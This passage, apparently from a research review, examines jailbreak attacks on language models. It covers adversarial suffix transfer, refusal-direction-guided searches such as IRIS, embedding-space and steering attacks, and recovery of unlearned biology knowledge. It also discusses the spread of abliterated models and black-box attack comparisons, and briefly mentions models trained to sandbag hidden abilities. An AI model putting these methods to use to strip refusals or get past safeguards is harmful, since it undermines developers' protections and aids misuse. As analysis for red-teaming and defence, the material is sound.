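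Ball and colleagues describe this as transfer from a more aligned model to a less aligned one. But Qwen was also the model on which suffixes transferred most easily between requests, so the asymmetry may have more to do with Qwen being easy to attack than with the other model being a good source. Results from other papers conflict on which source model works best. In *Snare* (2026), which compared three source models, suffixes made on Llama 3 8B transferred best. In *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* (Huang, Shah and colleagues, 2025), the best GCG suffix from an early Mistral model worked on 92% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, while the best from Llama 3 worked on 50%.

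### Guiding the search with the refusal direction

Ball and colleagues tested whether an attacker could use these correlations by changing GCG to favor suffixes with a larger push on Llama 3.2. Of the six strengths they tried for this preference, the best raised average success from 1.38% to 2.14%, and two did worse than the ordinary search. Favoring a larger orthogonal shift raised success from 1.45% to 2.65%, but that test was much smaller, with 53 successes against 29.

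Both gains are probably a little too high, because the researchers chose the best strength using the same results they reported. The experiment also measured transfer between requests on one model and didn't try the improved suffixes on another. In a separate test, the researchers reworded requests and found that versions less aligned with refusal were easier to jailbreak, but the correlations were very weak (−0.08 for Qwen and −0.18 for Llama 3.2).

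Huang and colleagues found a far larger gain with an attack called IRIS, which adds a penalty on activity along the refusal direction to an existing search, GCG. They made a separate suffix for each of 50 harmful requests to Llama 3 8B, a 2024 model. IRIS succeeded on 58% of the requests and GCG on 2%. IRIS also replaced GCG's stock agreeable opening with a more natural one, but this explains little of the difference, because the success rate was 50% with the penalty and the stock opening.

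Studies by Akar and by Cakar and colleagues found much smaller gains from the refusal direction. Their searches targeted only that direction, while IRIS also targeted an agreeable opening. The second target may keep the search from settling on suffixes that remove the refusal without producing a harmful answer. This is only a possible explanation, because the studies also used different models and judges.

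The suffixes that IRIS made on Llama 3 transferred well to some open models. They succeeded on 82% to 90% of requests to Vicuna and two versions of Mistral, compared with 8% to 44% for GCG's suffixes. On Llama 2, IRIS's suffixes succeeded on only 8% of requests and GCG's on none.

For closed models, Huang and colleagues chose the suffix that had worked on the most requests and tried it once on each of 50 new ones. They also added the refusal penalty to AutoDAN, an automated attack that revises a hand-written jailbreak. They also compared against SCAV, an earlier attack guided by a classifier trained on activations. Every attack used Llama 3 as its source, and the target models below all date from before 2025.

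| Target | GCG | GCG with refusal penalty | AutoDAN | AutoDAN with refusal penalty | SCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 20% | 86% | 72% | 90% | 72% |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 30% | 14% | 52% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 2% | 22% | 56% | 76% | 60% |
| GPT-4o mini | 2% | 22% | 60% | 86% | 70% |

The refusal penalty raised GCG's success by 20 to 66 points and AutoDAN's by 18 to 38, but the test used only 50 requests, so the margins of error are wide. This is the best evidence that knowledge of an open model's internals can strengthen an attack on a closed one. The table also shows that AutoDAN without the penalty did far better than GCG with it on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, so starting from a hand-written prompt helped more than knowing the refusal direction.

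AutoDAN with the penalty also worked on early reasoning models. It succeeded on 48% of requests to o1-preview, 54% to o1-mini, 66% to o3-mini and 90% to DeepSeek's reasoning model. These figures depend on the judge. On a different set of 200 requests, the attack's success rate on GPT-4o mini was 58% according to one classifier and 73% according to another.

IRIS wasn't always the strongest attack. SCAV did about as well on GPT-4. When the attacker could try all 50 suffixes on every request, SCAV matched or beat IRIS on all four models in the comparison, with success rates of 92% to IRIS's 86% on GPT-4o and 80% to 78% on o3-mini. IRIS was better at finding one suffix that worked widely. With a single suffix on o3-mini, it reached 66% and SCAV 40%. SCAV also relies on activations, so its results show only that attackers can do about as well with a different internal target, not that they can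 do without interpretability. On a version of Mistral 7B that its developers had hardened against jailbreaks, adding the refusal penalty to AutoDAN lowered its success rate from 70% to 56%.

More detailed knowledge of the model's internals didn't reliably help either. A version of IRIS that targeted features from a sparse autoencoder succeeded on 16% of requests to Llama 3, compared with 58% for the main version. The autoencoder version's suffixes transferred better to Llama 2, where they succeeded on 20% of requests, compared with 8% for the main version's. A version combining both approaches reached 30% on Llama 3 and 32% on Llama 2.

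### Why the two gains differ so much

The 2.1% and the 58% measure different things. Ball and colleagues' 2.1% is an average over every suffix and request in their test, including suffixes that rarely worked. Huang and colleagues' 58% is the success rate on the requests the suffixes were made for, and their results on closed models come from the best of 50 suffixes or from trying all 50.

The average success rate across suffixes can be low even when one suffix is very strong. If 49 suffixes each worked on 1% of requests and one worked on 50%, the average would be just under 2%.

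Keeping only the best suffix can produce a large gain without any interpretability. Huang and colleagues used ordinary GCG to make suffixes for Llama 3, each optimized on a single request, and 2% worked on the request they were made for. The best of those suffixes worked on 18% of all the requests. On Llama 2, the figures were 34% and 88%. They attribute the difference partly to luck, since repeated runs of the search produce suffixes of very different quality, and partly to some requests being better starting points than others.

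The two groups also formulated the refusal penalty differently and applied it to different models, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 1 billion. Ball and colleagues wanted to check a statistical finding, while Huang and colleagues tried several configurations to find the strongest attack. To learn why the gains differed, someone would have to run both searches on the same models and report results for the average suffix as well as the best one. For now, the small gain is better evidence of how a typical suffix performs, while the large gain is better evidence of what a persistent attacker could have achieved against models of 2024 and early 2025.

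### Suffixes that fail to transfer

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, challenged the belief that GCG suffixes usually work on other models. They made suffixes using the groups of open models that Zou and colleagues had found to be the most effective sources, then tested them on 13 open models. Some suffixes worked on Vicuna, Koala and similar models, but the suffixes barely raised the rate of harmful replies on the six models trained with human feedback or DPO.

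Suffixes didn't transfer reliably even between the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. Two other automated attacks, including AutoDAN, transferred just as inconsistently. The researchers did reproduce Zou and colleagues' results on several of the models used in the original work. They conclude that their findings differ because they tested a wider range of target models.

The published version of Meade and colleagues' paper, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025), makes the narrower claim that transferable suffixes may exist for models trained with human feedback, but GCG doesn't find them reliably. This is compatible with Huang and colleagues' finding that fewer than 10% of suffixes worked widely across requests and models. Meade and colleagues made only three suffixes for each group of source models. If the true share is 10%, there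 is about a 73% chance (0.9³) that none of the three would work widely. The share could be different in Meade and colleagues' experiments, because they optimized each suffix on 25 requests at once.

Some suffixes may fail to transfer because they barely work even on the model they were made on. Suffixes made directly on the larger Llama 2 model raised its rate of harmful replies by an average of only 4 percentage points.

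The type of training only partly explains how easily adversarial suffixes break a model. Models trained only on example answers often refused plain harmful requests about as well as models trained in other ways, but suffixes broke them much more easily. However, a small model that Meade and colleagues trained with DPO was as easy to break as its counterpart trained without DPO. They suggest that model size and training data may also matter.

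They also tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and saw substantial transfer only to GPT-3.5 Turbo. They were reluctant to draw conclusions from either result because OpenAI might have patched the models against known suffixes, and outsiders can't see what filters or system prompts surround them. The same uncertainty applies to any success rate on a closed model. A failure could mean that the suffix didn't affect refusal, or that it did but something else blocked the reply.

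### Explanations that don't depend on refusal

*Guiding not Forcing* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains poor transfer without looking at activations. It argues that GCG favors suffixes that suit a single model's usual wording and formatting, because GCG rewards only one exact opening to the response.

Loosening this requirement raised average success on seven other models from 18.4% to 50.3% with Llama 3 8B as the source, and from 20.5% to 49.9% with Llama 2 7B. The baseline was a slightly improved version of GCG. Success on Llama 3 itself also rose, from 31.5% to 85.2%, so an overly strict target seems to hinder the search even on the source model.

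*AnchorRep* adds some support for this explanation. Suffixes that scored poorly on GCG's own measure transferred to other requests 71.3% of the time, compared with 46.3% for those that scored well. *AnchorRep* suggests this is because a longer search fits a suffix too closely to its original request.

Yang and colleagues' gains were largest on weakly defended models. For attacks developed on Llama 3, success on Vicuna rose from 17.8% to 88.2%, but on GPT-4 it rose only from 5.8% to 13.5%, and on Gemma 7B from 0.3% to 10.7%. Their method also added ordinary instructions to the prompt, which may have contributed to the improvement. Nobody has compared the method with IRIS using the same requests and judge. But the results show that attackers can greatly improve transfer without knowing how a model represents refusal, so not all of IRIS's advantage over GCG should be attributed to interpretability.

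Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, looked for an explanation in how models represent text in general. They ran 33 types of jailbreak on 313 harmful requests with 20 open models, and compared every pair of models. To measure how similar two models are, they used harmless prompts and recorded which other prompts each model placed nearest to each one:

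similarity = neighbor links found in both models / neighbor links found in either

If one model places prompts 1, 2 and 3 nearest to a given prompt and the other places 2, 3 and 4 nearest, the models share two of the four links, so their similarity for that prompt is 0.5.

Angell and colleagues found that the harmfulness of one model's response to a jailbreak better predicted the jailbreak's success on a second model when the two models represented text similarly. By this measure, transfer was never weak between very similar models, but it was also strong between some dissimilar ones. When they trained one model to become more similar to another, jailbreaks that worked on the first succeeded more often on the second, which is causal evidence that similarity helps jailbreaks transfer. They measured similarity on harmless prompts, so the shared weakness may lie in how the models represent text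 generally, and not only in a shared refusal mechanism.

The refusal direction also seems to carry over between models. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) compared ordinary language models with state-space models, which carry information through a text in a running summary instead of using attention. Rotating one model's vectors was enough to align them with the other's. A rotation changes the directions of vectors but not their lengths or the angles between them. For example, a quarter-turn would take the refusal direction (0.8, 0.6) in one model to (−0.6, 0.8) in the other. Removing the rotated direction made the second model answer many more harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse than removing a random direction did.

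That plausibly explains why suppressing refusal in one model can suppress it in another. But attackers can't directly use the rotation on closed models, because calculating it requires access to both models' activations. Developers have that access, and Bosco and Srinivasan found that a harm detector trained on one model also worked on another after the rotation.

Defenders can also use the transfer of text jailbreaks between models. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) studies whether jailbreaks aimed at large models also work on small ones, which would let a small model screen prompts before they reach the large model. In one example, a jailbreak made for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model also produced an unsafe reply from a 125-million-parameter model.

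A defender can also disrupt transfer between two nearly identical models. *Snare* describes extra training designed to mislead the search for suffixes. Suffixes made on three original models worked well on those models but never on the versions with the extra training. A system can therefore share an architecture and most of its weights with an open model without being vulnerable to the same suffixes.

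### Transfer to current deployed systems

A suffix that stops a closed model from refusing may still have to get past separate filters on the input or output. Huang and colleagues tested 2,500 combinations of suffix and request on o1-mini. An input filter blocked 1,023, the model refused 939, and 538 succeeded. The best suffix got past the filter on 48 of 50 requests, but the model then refused many of them.

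Later systems have been harder to attack. *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026) tested several automated attacks on GPT-5, a 2025 model. The existing attacks never succeeded, and the two new ones succeeded 1.67% and 18.67% of the time. The stronger new attack had succeeded 46.67% of the time on the earlier GPT-4.1. In many of the failures on GPT-5, the model apparently began to write a harmful answer before an external filter replaced it with a refusal. If so, the attacks overcame the model's own refusal more often than they succeeded overall.

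*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) tests GCG more directly, but for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while doing a task for someone else. Suffixes made on a small Qwen model succeeded in roughly 22% to 36% of attempts on other Qwen models, but in under 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and in at most 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Success rates could be different for jailbreaks, which have to make a model answer a harmful request rather than make an agent follow the wrong instructions. The suffixes also came from ordinary GCG, and there doesn't seem to be a public test of suffixes guided by the refusal direction on these systems or their successors.

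Some safeguards now use the model's internals too. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Anthropic that includes probes on the model's activations, which an outside attacker can't see. A suffix made to suppress refusal on an open model might not remove the internal signal that a request is harmful, so such a probe could still detect it.

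None of this makes current systems secure against other jailbreaks. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. Finding them can take much more work than before. For requests about biological misuse, the time an expert needed rose about 40-fold between two models released six months apart. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reports an increase from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months, and found that open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. A model's general capability was only weakly related to its resistance, which suggests that resistance depends more on how much work developers put into safeguards.

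*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from the research organization FAR.AI, reports that a low-effort attack costs between $58 and more than $14,000, depending on the frontier model. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. These results show that closed systems can still be broken, but because they cover many kinds of attack, they don't show that findings about open models' internals help to break them.

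## What can be done by perturbing a model's internal vectors directly?

Someone who runs a model on their own hardware can change its internal values in three places. An embedding-space attack alters the vectors that enter the model. A latent perturbation alters activations while the model runs, as Arditi and colleagues did when they removed the refusal direction. Weight editing alters the model itself, either through fine-tuning or through a direct calculation, such as one that removes the refusal direction permanently. The first two work only while someone is applying them, whereas weight edits last and anyone can copy the edited model.

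### Why vectors are easier to search than text

A suffix search must choose from a fixed list of tokens. Gradients show how the result would change if an input vector moved slightly in some direction, but usually no token matches the new vector.

Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, with the vectors (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the search starts at (0, 0). The gradient shows that a small step towards (1, 1) would make an agreeable opening more likely. An embedding-space attack can move to (0.1, 0.1), compute a new gradient there and continue. GCG has to move all the way to (1, 0) or (0, 1), and the gradient at the starting point may be a poor guide to the effect of such a large step. GCG therefore has to run the model on many candidate replacements to find one that helps.

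It is impossible to try every string. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that there are vastly more 20-token strings than particles in the known universe. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 100,000²⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰, such strings.

These attacks don't work through an ordinary chat service, because it accepts only text and no text produces a vector that lies between those of real tokens.

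### Attacks on the input vectors

In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) present embedding-space attacks as a threat to open models. They kept the weights and the harmful request unchanged, added a few vectors after the request, and optimized those vectors to make the model begin its reply by agreeing. They put no limit on how far the vectors could move. They attacked Llama 2, Vicuna, Mistral and LlamaGuard, all 2023 models with about 7 billion parameters.

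Separate vectors for each request succeeded on 100% of requests on every model, except in one test on Vicuna, where they succeeded on 99.4%. Getting an agreeable reply took nine optimization steps on average, reportedly four orders of magnitude faster than comparable searches for text.

The 100% success rate comes from a generous measure, which counts an attack on a request as successful if any reply produced during the search lacked a stock refusal phrase. In one case, allowing several replies raised the success rate from 68.5% to 100%. A separate classifier detected significantly more toxic language in replies from three of the four models, but it often missed subtler harm, and the researchers didn't check whether the answers were correct.

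Someone who has a model's weights can already fine-tune it to comply with harmful requests, but one experiment suggests that perturbing its internal vectors is slightly more reliable and takes fewer resources. Schwinn and colleagues optimized one set of vectors on a quarter of their harmful requests and tested it on the rest. It succeeded 93.6% of the time on Llama 2, compared with 88.8% for a version of the model that they had fine-tuned to comply. Producing the vectors also took less memory and required no examples of harmful answers.

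None of this required knowing how refusal works. Like GCG, the search optimized for an agreeable opening to the model's reply, and its advantage came from access to the internal vectors.

### Recovering what a model was trained to forget

Some developers respond to misuse by training the model to refuse and also trying to remove its dangerous knowledge. Machine unlearning is further training meant to make a model forget particular material without retraining it from scratch. Schwinn and colleagues tested unlearning on a version of Llama 2 trained to forget the Harry Potter books, using 55 questions about the books.

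| Model | Method | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One answer per question | 34.5% |
| Unlearned | One answer per question | 3.6% |
| Unlearned | 100 sampled answers per question | 27.8% |
| Unlearned | Best embedding-space attack | 30.9% |
| Unlearned | Attack combined with sampling | 38.2% |

Much of the knowledge was evidently still in the model. But repeated sampling recovered almost as much of it as the attack did, without changing any vectors. In the last three rows, the model also gets credit if only one of its many answers is correct, so the 38.2% doesn't mean that it had more knowledge than the original.

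A second test used a benchmark about invented authors. Llama 2 was first trained on this material and then made to unlearn it. The attack raised the overlap between its answers and the correct ones from below 0.3 to about 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, tested whether such a success proves that the model remembers anything. They counted how many added vectors it took to extract each answer in the same benchmark. A version of Llama 2 trained on material about the invented authors needed 2.95 on average, seven unlearned versions needed between 3.06 and 3.40, and the ordinary Llama 2, which was never trained on that material, needed 3.07. None of the differences was statistically significant.

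They then optimized vectors to make the models produce random characters, which no model could have memorized. One vector was enough for a string of 150 characters, and ten were enough for more than 400.

This is possible because a single input vector can hold the whole answer, which the model then only has to decode. A string of 150 characters, each drawn at random from 94, contains about 980 bits of information. Choosing one of Llama 2's 32,000 tokens conveys only about 15 bits, but one of its input vectors has 4,096 entries of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits in total.

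This rules out any audit that optimizes the vectors for the answer itself, as Chen and colleagues did. It is less of a problem for Schwinn and colleagues' results, because they optimized for an agreeable opening that didn't contain the answer. The rest of the response had to come from the model, though some of it could have been guesswork. Running the same attack on a model that had never seen the material would show how much could be guessed.

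### Do steered activations resemble real ones?

Researchers can steer a model by adding a vector to its activations, but this may put the model into a state that no prompt could produce. If so, the model's behavior in that state may reveal little about how vulnerable it is to jailbreak prompts.

Winninger and colleagues ran Llama 3.2 1B on harmful requests in four conditions: unaltered, with random added text, with suffixes optimized against the refusal direction, and with direct steering away from refusal. In the deeper layers, the activations from the first three conditions looked alike, while the steered activations remained clearly separate.

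The steered activations also drifted back towards refusal between the layers where the researchers intervened, while the optimized suffixes kept the refusal signal low even at layers the optimization hadn't targeted. Winninger and colleagues suggest that later layers partly correct an activation that the model would never normally produce. The comparison used one small model, and the steering strength differed from the target set for the suffixes, which may explain some of the difference.

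Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that almost surely no prompt reproduces a steered model's activations exactly. Their argument starts from the fact that a model's vocabulary and maximum prompt length are finite, so the number of possible prompts is finite too. The activations those prompts produce are isolated points in a continuous space, and the probability that steering moves an activation exactly onto one of them is zero.

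Steering vectors are a harder case because researchers compute them from the model's own activations rather than choosing them at random. Mishra and colleagues prove that the result still holds for a difference in means, the method Arditi and colleagues used to find the refusal direction. Even if someone chose a vector to produce an exact match at one token, the match would almost surely fail at the next.

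By itself, the theorem implies little about safety, because it applies equally to a change so small that the reply stays the same. A jailbreak only has to produce an activation close enough to the steered one to have the same effect, and Mishra and colleagues leave the question of closeness to future work. The proof also assumes unlimited numerical precision. Real computers round their numbers, but the experimental results held up in a model with heavily rounded weights.

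Those experiments are more informative about distance. On three models with up to about a billion parameters, the researchers tried to reconstruct prompts from activations, one token at a time. This worked for natural activations but failed at the first token for steered ones. When they took the nearest available tokens anyway, they mostly recovered the original prompt, which the model refused as usual.

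Long prompts filled with examples of a model complying with harmful requests were more successful as jailbreaks when they contained more examples, but the added examples also moved the model's activations further from those produced by steering. These prompts must have overcome refusal through a different internal mechanism.

A prompt can reproduce one effect of steering without the others. Winninger and colleagues' suffixes lowered the refusal signal as much as steering did, but the activations otherwise resembled those of ordinary text. Stopping a refusal by steering therefore doesn't show how hard it would be to find a prompt that does the same.

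A model's vulnerability to text attacks can also differ in practice from its vulnerability to steering. Mishra and colleagues tried a simple text attack and a steering attack on 572 harmful requests, counting any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success.

| Model | No attack | Simple text attack | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 3.8% | 92.8% | 99.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, trained to withstand latent perturbations | 0% | 0% | 91.0% |

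Steering worked on the hardened model almost as often as on the original. The text attack never succeeded against the hardened model, but that shows only that the model can resist that one attack, which was far simpler than an optimized suffix.

### Testing for the worst case

Even if these attacks are stronger than anything a user could type, they might still be useful as a safety test. Che and colleagues compare this to designing buildings to hold several times the expected load. Testing a model with prompts can only establish a minimum for how badly it might behave, since a better prompt may exist. For an open-weight model, tampering is a realistic threat because anyone who downloads the weights can do it. Che and colleagues note that Meta didn't mention such attacks in its published accounts of testing Llama 2 and Llama 3.

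Researchers used eight unlearning methods to remove knowledge of potentially dangerous biology from Llama 3 8B, then tried to recover it with five text attacks and six kinds of tampering, including perturbed inputs, perturbed activations and fine-tuning. The figures below are scores on a multiple-choice test where guessing would give about 25%. The original model scored 70%.

| Unlearning method | After unlearning | Best text attack | Best tampering attack |
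|---|---|---|---|
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Tampering brought back nearly all the knowledge that the first method seemed to have removed when tested with text alone. The researchers could undo leading unlearning methods within 16 steps of fine-tuning. The last method resisted tampering best, but that model often struggled to write fluent text, so it had lost much more than its knowledge of biology.

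Che and colleagues required each attack to work on any question, so that it couldn't contain the answer to a particular one. This guarded against the problem that Chen and colleagues identified.

In these tests, models more vulnerable to tampering also tended to be more vulnerable to text attacks, and fine-tuning usually recovered more than the best text attack did. A developer of a closed model could therefore use tampering to get a cautious estimate of what future prompts might achieve. The evidence comes from variants of a single 8-billion-parameter model and five known text attacks, so the estimate isn't a guarantee.

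A worst-case test can also fail by being too weak, as happened with a well-known hardened model. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) introduced a form of training that disrupts the activations behind harmful replies, and reported that an embedding-space attack succeeded 9.6% of the time on a Llama 3 8B model trained this way. Huang and colleagues later tried a single suffix that they had made with their IRIS attack on the ordinary Llama 3, and it succeeded on 25% of requests from the same benchmark. When they tried 50 suffixes on each request, the success rate was 65%.

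Those results can't both describe the worst case. Any suffix is a sequence of vectors, so an attacker who can add enough freely chosen vectors can do at least as well as one limited to text. The 9.6% must therefore have come from a poor search. Huang and colleagues copied that figure from the circuit-breaker paper without rerunning the attack, so their comparison is better evidence about the original test than about the relative strength of the two approaches.

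Schwinn and Geisler (2024) had already run a better test in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*. They repeated the embedding-space attack with a few changes to the search and used the same scoring script.

| Embedding-space attack | Hardened Llama 3 8B | Hardened Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original evaluation | 9.6% | 15.7% |
| Improved search | 51.7% | 57.2% |
| Improved search, any of 20 replies counts | 100% | 100% |

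The rise from 9.6% to 51.7% is the fair comparison, because the last row also gives the attacker more chances. Schwinn and Geisler read two samples of 20 replies and found one false success in the first and three missed successes in the second, so the judge probably wasn't inflating the results.

The same attack also reached a 100% success rate on three models without circuit breakers, so it can't show which models are safer. Schwinn and Geisler recommend it as a sanity check. If a model seems to withstand unlimited changes to its input vectors, the most likely explanation is that the attack is faulty. They don't present the result as a realistic measure of the risk to closed models.

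*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports the same difficulty with activations in models trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. A fixed change to the activations restored 99% of the hidden ability. After circuit-breaker training, the same change restored none of it (−11%, meaning performance got slightly worse), and fine-tuning restored at most 19%.

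The paper describes the ability as "gated, not destroyed", and claims only that the fixed interventions it tested don't work. It notes that embedding-space attacks tailored to each input do break models trained with circuit breakers. An evaluator who tried only the fixed interventions could easily have reported that the ability was gone.

### The spread of edited models

Weight editing has had the most visible effect outside research. *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, the 2024 blog post that preceded Arditi and colleagues' paper, argued that publishing the method created no new risk, because people could already remove refusal cheaply by fine-tuning and the developers of every model studied had also published versions without safety training.

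In a later comment on the post, someone who was evidently one of the project's supervisors partly retracted this, writing "I was wrong on that one". The commenter had assumed that anyone who cared enough would just fine-tune a model. But about 5,000 models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing website, came to have "abliterated" in their names, which is the usual term for an adaptation of the method. Three of them had over 100,000 downloads each. The commenter attributed the demand to the method's low cost and to the software and tutorials others wrote for it.

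A higher count, the broadest in a published study, comes from *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025), which searched Hugging Face for safety-related keywords and retrieved records for 8,608 repositories. The number of distinct models with the refusal direction removed must be smaller, because the count includes models that lost their refusals in other ways and repositories can hold compressed copies of the same model. More than half of the models came in a file format suited to consumer hardware.

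Hugging Face (2026) reported more than 2 million public models in 2025, so the 8,608 repositories would be about 0.4% of the total. Some still get heavy use. A June 2026 listing on Hugging Face shows 437,000 downloads for one model labeled "uncensored", but the label doesn't show how its maker removed the refusals, and one person or program can download a model many times.

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) cites earlier research showing that cybercriminals increasingly build malicious services on uncensored models. That doesn't establish that they needed the refusal-direction method, because a criminal group with some technical skill could have fine-tuned a model or downloaded one that somebody else had fine-tuned. The supervisor similarly commented that jailbroken open models would have been available without the method.

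Models with refusal removed would probably exist without this method, but there would probably be fewer of them, and they would appear later. Because the edit needs no harmful training examples and little computing power, hobbyists can apply it to far more models, including new and more capable ones. The number of edited models suggests that this ease mattered to many people. The edit doesn't give a model any knowledge it lacked, so the harm depends on what the underlying model can do.

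The developer of a closed model can respond to a new attack by retraining the model, adding a filter or closing accounts. None of this works on weights that people have already downloaded, because the developer can't recall the copies. A method discovered next year will work on the copies people have today.

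## Do attackers gain more from interpretability than from automated black-box search?

Someone can attack a closed model without knowing anything about refusal directions, by having another language model write jailbreaks until one works. The value of interpretability to this attacker is its uplift, or how much the best attack that uses it outperforms the best attack that doesn't.

### Two ways to measure uplift

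Uplift can mean more success for the same budget, or a lower cost for the same success:

extra success = s₁(B) − s₀(B)

cost ratio = C₀(τ) / C₁(τ)

Here s(B) is the share of requests that an attack breaks within a budget B, and C(τ) is the smallest budget at which it breaks a share τ. The subscript 1 marks the attack that uses the knowledge, and 0 marks the best attack without it.

The two measures can give very different impressions of the same pair of attacks. Suppose an ordinary attack succeeds on 50% of requests within 20 tries but needs 200 tries to reach 55%, while an informed attack reaches 55% within 20. The informed attack's success rate at 20 tries is only 5 points higher, but the ordinary attack needs 10 times as many tries to reach 55%. Success often levels off like this once only the hardest requests remain.

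How much one attack outperforms another also depends on how many calls to the target model are allowed. In *Fair ASR*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave 11 black-box attacks the same call limit. On Llama-3.1-8B, an attack in which a second model rewrites the prompt succeeded on 60.5% of requests within five calls, compared with 43.5% for one that sends random variations of the request. Within 100 calls, the random variations did better, succeeding on 96.0% of requests compared with 91.5% for rewriting.

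To isolate the effect of knowledge, a researcher has to control for the target (including any filters around it), the requests, the judge, the number of tries, the compute, and the skill of the people involved. Compute has no single measure, and an attack can be low on one measure and high on another. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolkit for testing models, therefore tracks calls, elapsed time and FLOPs (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps in a computation) separately.

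Human work is even harder to count. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) points out that a jailbreak copied from the internet would count as using zero FLOPs, however much work went into it. Such a count would also miss the work behind interpretability attacks. Finding the refusal direction took a research project, but an attacker can now reuse the published method with little effort.

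### How much did the refusal direction help against GPT-4o?

On GPT-4o, a 2024 model, Huang and colleagues found that the AutoDAN search broke 76% of 50 requests with IRIS's refusal penalty and 56% without it, a difference of 20 points. If the two results came from independent samples, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.76 × 0.24 / 50 + 0.56 × 0.44 / 50) ≈ 0.093

An approximate 95% interval (the estimate ± 1.96 standard errors) runs from 2 to 38 points, so the benefit could be anywhere from almost nothing to very large.

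The samples weren't independent, because both attacks were tested on the same 50 requests. If IRIS succeeded on every request that AutoDAN did, the interval would narrow to between 9 and 31 points. If their successes overlapped as little as their totals allow, it would widen to between −2 and 42. Some requests are easier for any attack, so the narrower interval is probably closer to the truth.

Even so, the interval reflects only the uncertainty from the choice of requests. Each success rate comes from one selected suffix, and another run of the search could have produced a much stronger or weaker one. Repeating the whole search several times with and without the penalty would give a better estimate of the benefit.

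The penalty also may not account for all 20 points, because IRIS changes the opening that the search aims for as well. On Llama 3, the penalty accounted for most of the gain, but that test used GCG rather than AutoDAN. Running AutoDAN with the new opening and no penalty would separate the two effects. Huang and colleagues tried a penalty of zero while tuning their attack, but they don't report the result.

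With 50 tries per request, the success rate rose to 86% for IRIS and 70% for AutoDAN. The difference shrank to 16 points, with an interval of roughly 0 to 32 under the same assumptions. SCAV reached 92%, but it also relies on activations.

The bigger problem with using the 20 points as a measure of uplift is that the baseline, AutoDAN, isn't the best alternative available to an attacker, though it was a natural choice for testing the penalty. In He and colleagues' comparison of 11 attacks, AutoDAN succeeded on an average of 27.7% of requests across five models, the second-lowest rate.

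### Black-box attacks on the same model

Huang et al. and He et al. both tested GPT-4o on 200 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, and used a version of the LlamaGuard classifier as a judge, so their results can be roughly compared.

| Attack on GPT-4o | Tries allowed per request | Success |
|---|---|---|
| IRIS, one suffix | 1 | 44% |
| IRIS, all suffixes | 50 | 80% |
| Hand-written templates (three sets) | 5 to 8 | 34.0% to 96.0% |
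| Random variations of the request | 100 | 54.5% |
| Attacks driven by a second language model (seven) | 100 | 15.0% to 98.5% |

The strongest attack in the last row averaged 3.8 calls per request, including 100 calls for each of the three requests it never broke. On the requests it did break, it averaged about 2.3 calls. IRIS's main attraction is that a ready-made suffix needs few calls to the target, but this black-box attack also needed few calls.

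The comparison has several weaknesses. The two teams used different versions of LlamaGuard, and HarmBench's classifier gave IRIS somewhat higher scores, 56% with one suffix and 83% with all of them. Huang and colleagues also report using system prompts in their evaluations, which can lower success rates considerably. And LlamaGuard classifies replies as safe or unsafe but doesn't measure whether they would be useful to an attacker. Still, these figures show no clear advantage for interpretability over the best black-box methods.

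The choice of method mattered a lot. The median for the seven attacks driven by a second model was 72.5%, below IRIS's 80%, so an attacker who picked one at random might have done worse than with IRIS. But attackers can learn from published comparisons which methods work, just as they can learn from published interpretability papers how to find the refusal direction.

He and colleagues also built a black-box attack from the most efficient parts of existing ones. It succeeded on 85% of requests to GPT-5, a 2025 model, within 20 calls to the target, and called its helper model an average of 7.19 times per request. GPT-4o judged the replies, and only the top score on its scale counted as success. An earlier study's best new attack had succeeded on GPT-5 only 18.67% of the time, though with different requests and a different judge. A low success rate for one automated attack is therefore poor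 evidence that a model can withstand others.

### Reasoning models and adaptive search

A capable language model can also do much of the planning. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) had four reasoning models converse with nine target models to try to get them to answer 70 harmful requests. Each attacking model received written instructions, then worked without supervision for ten turns.

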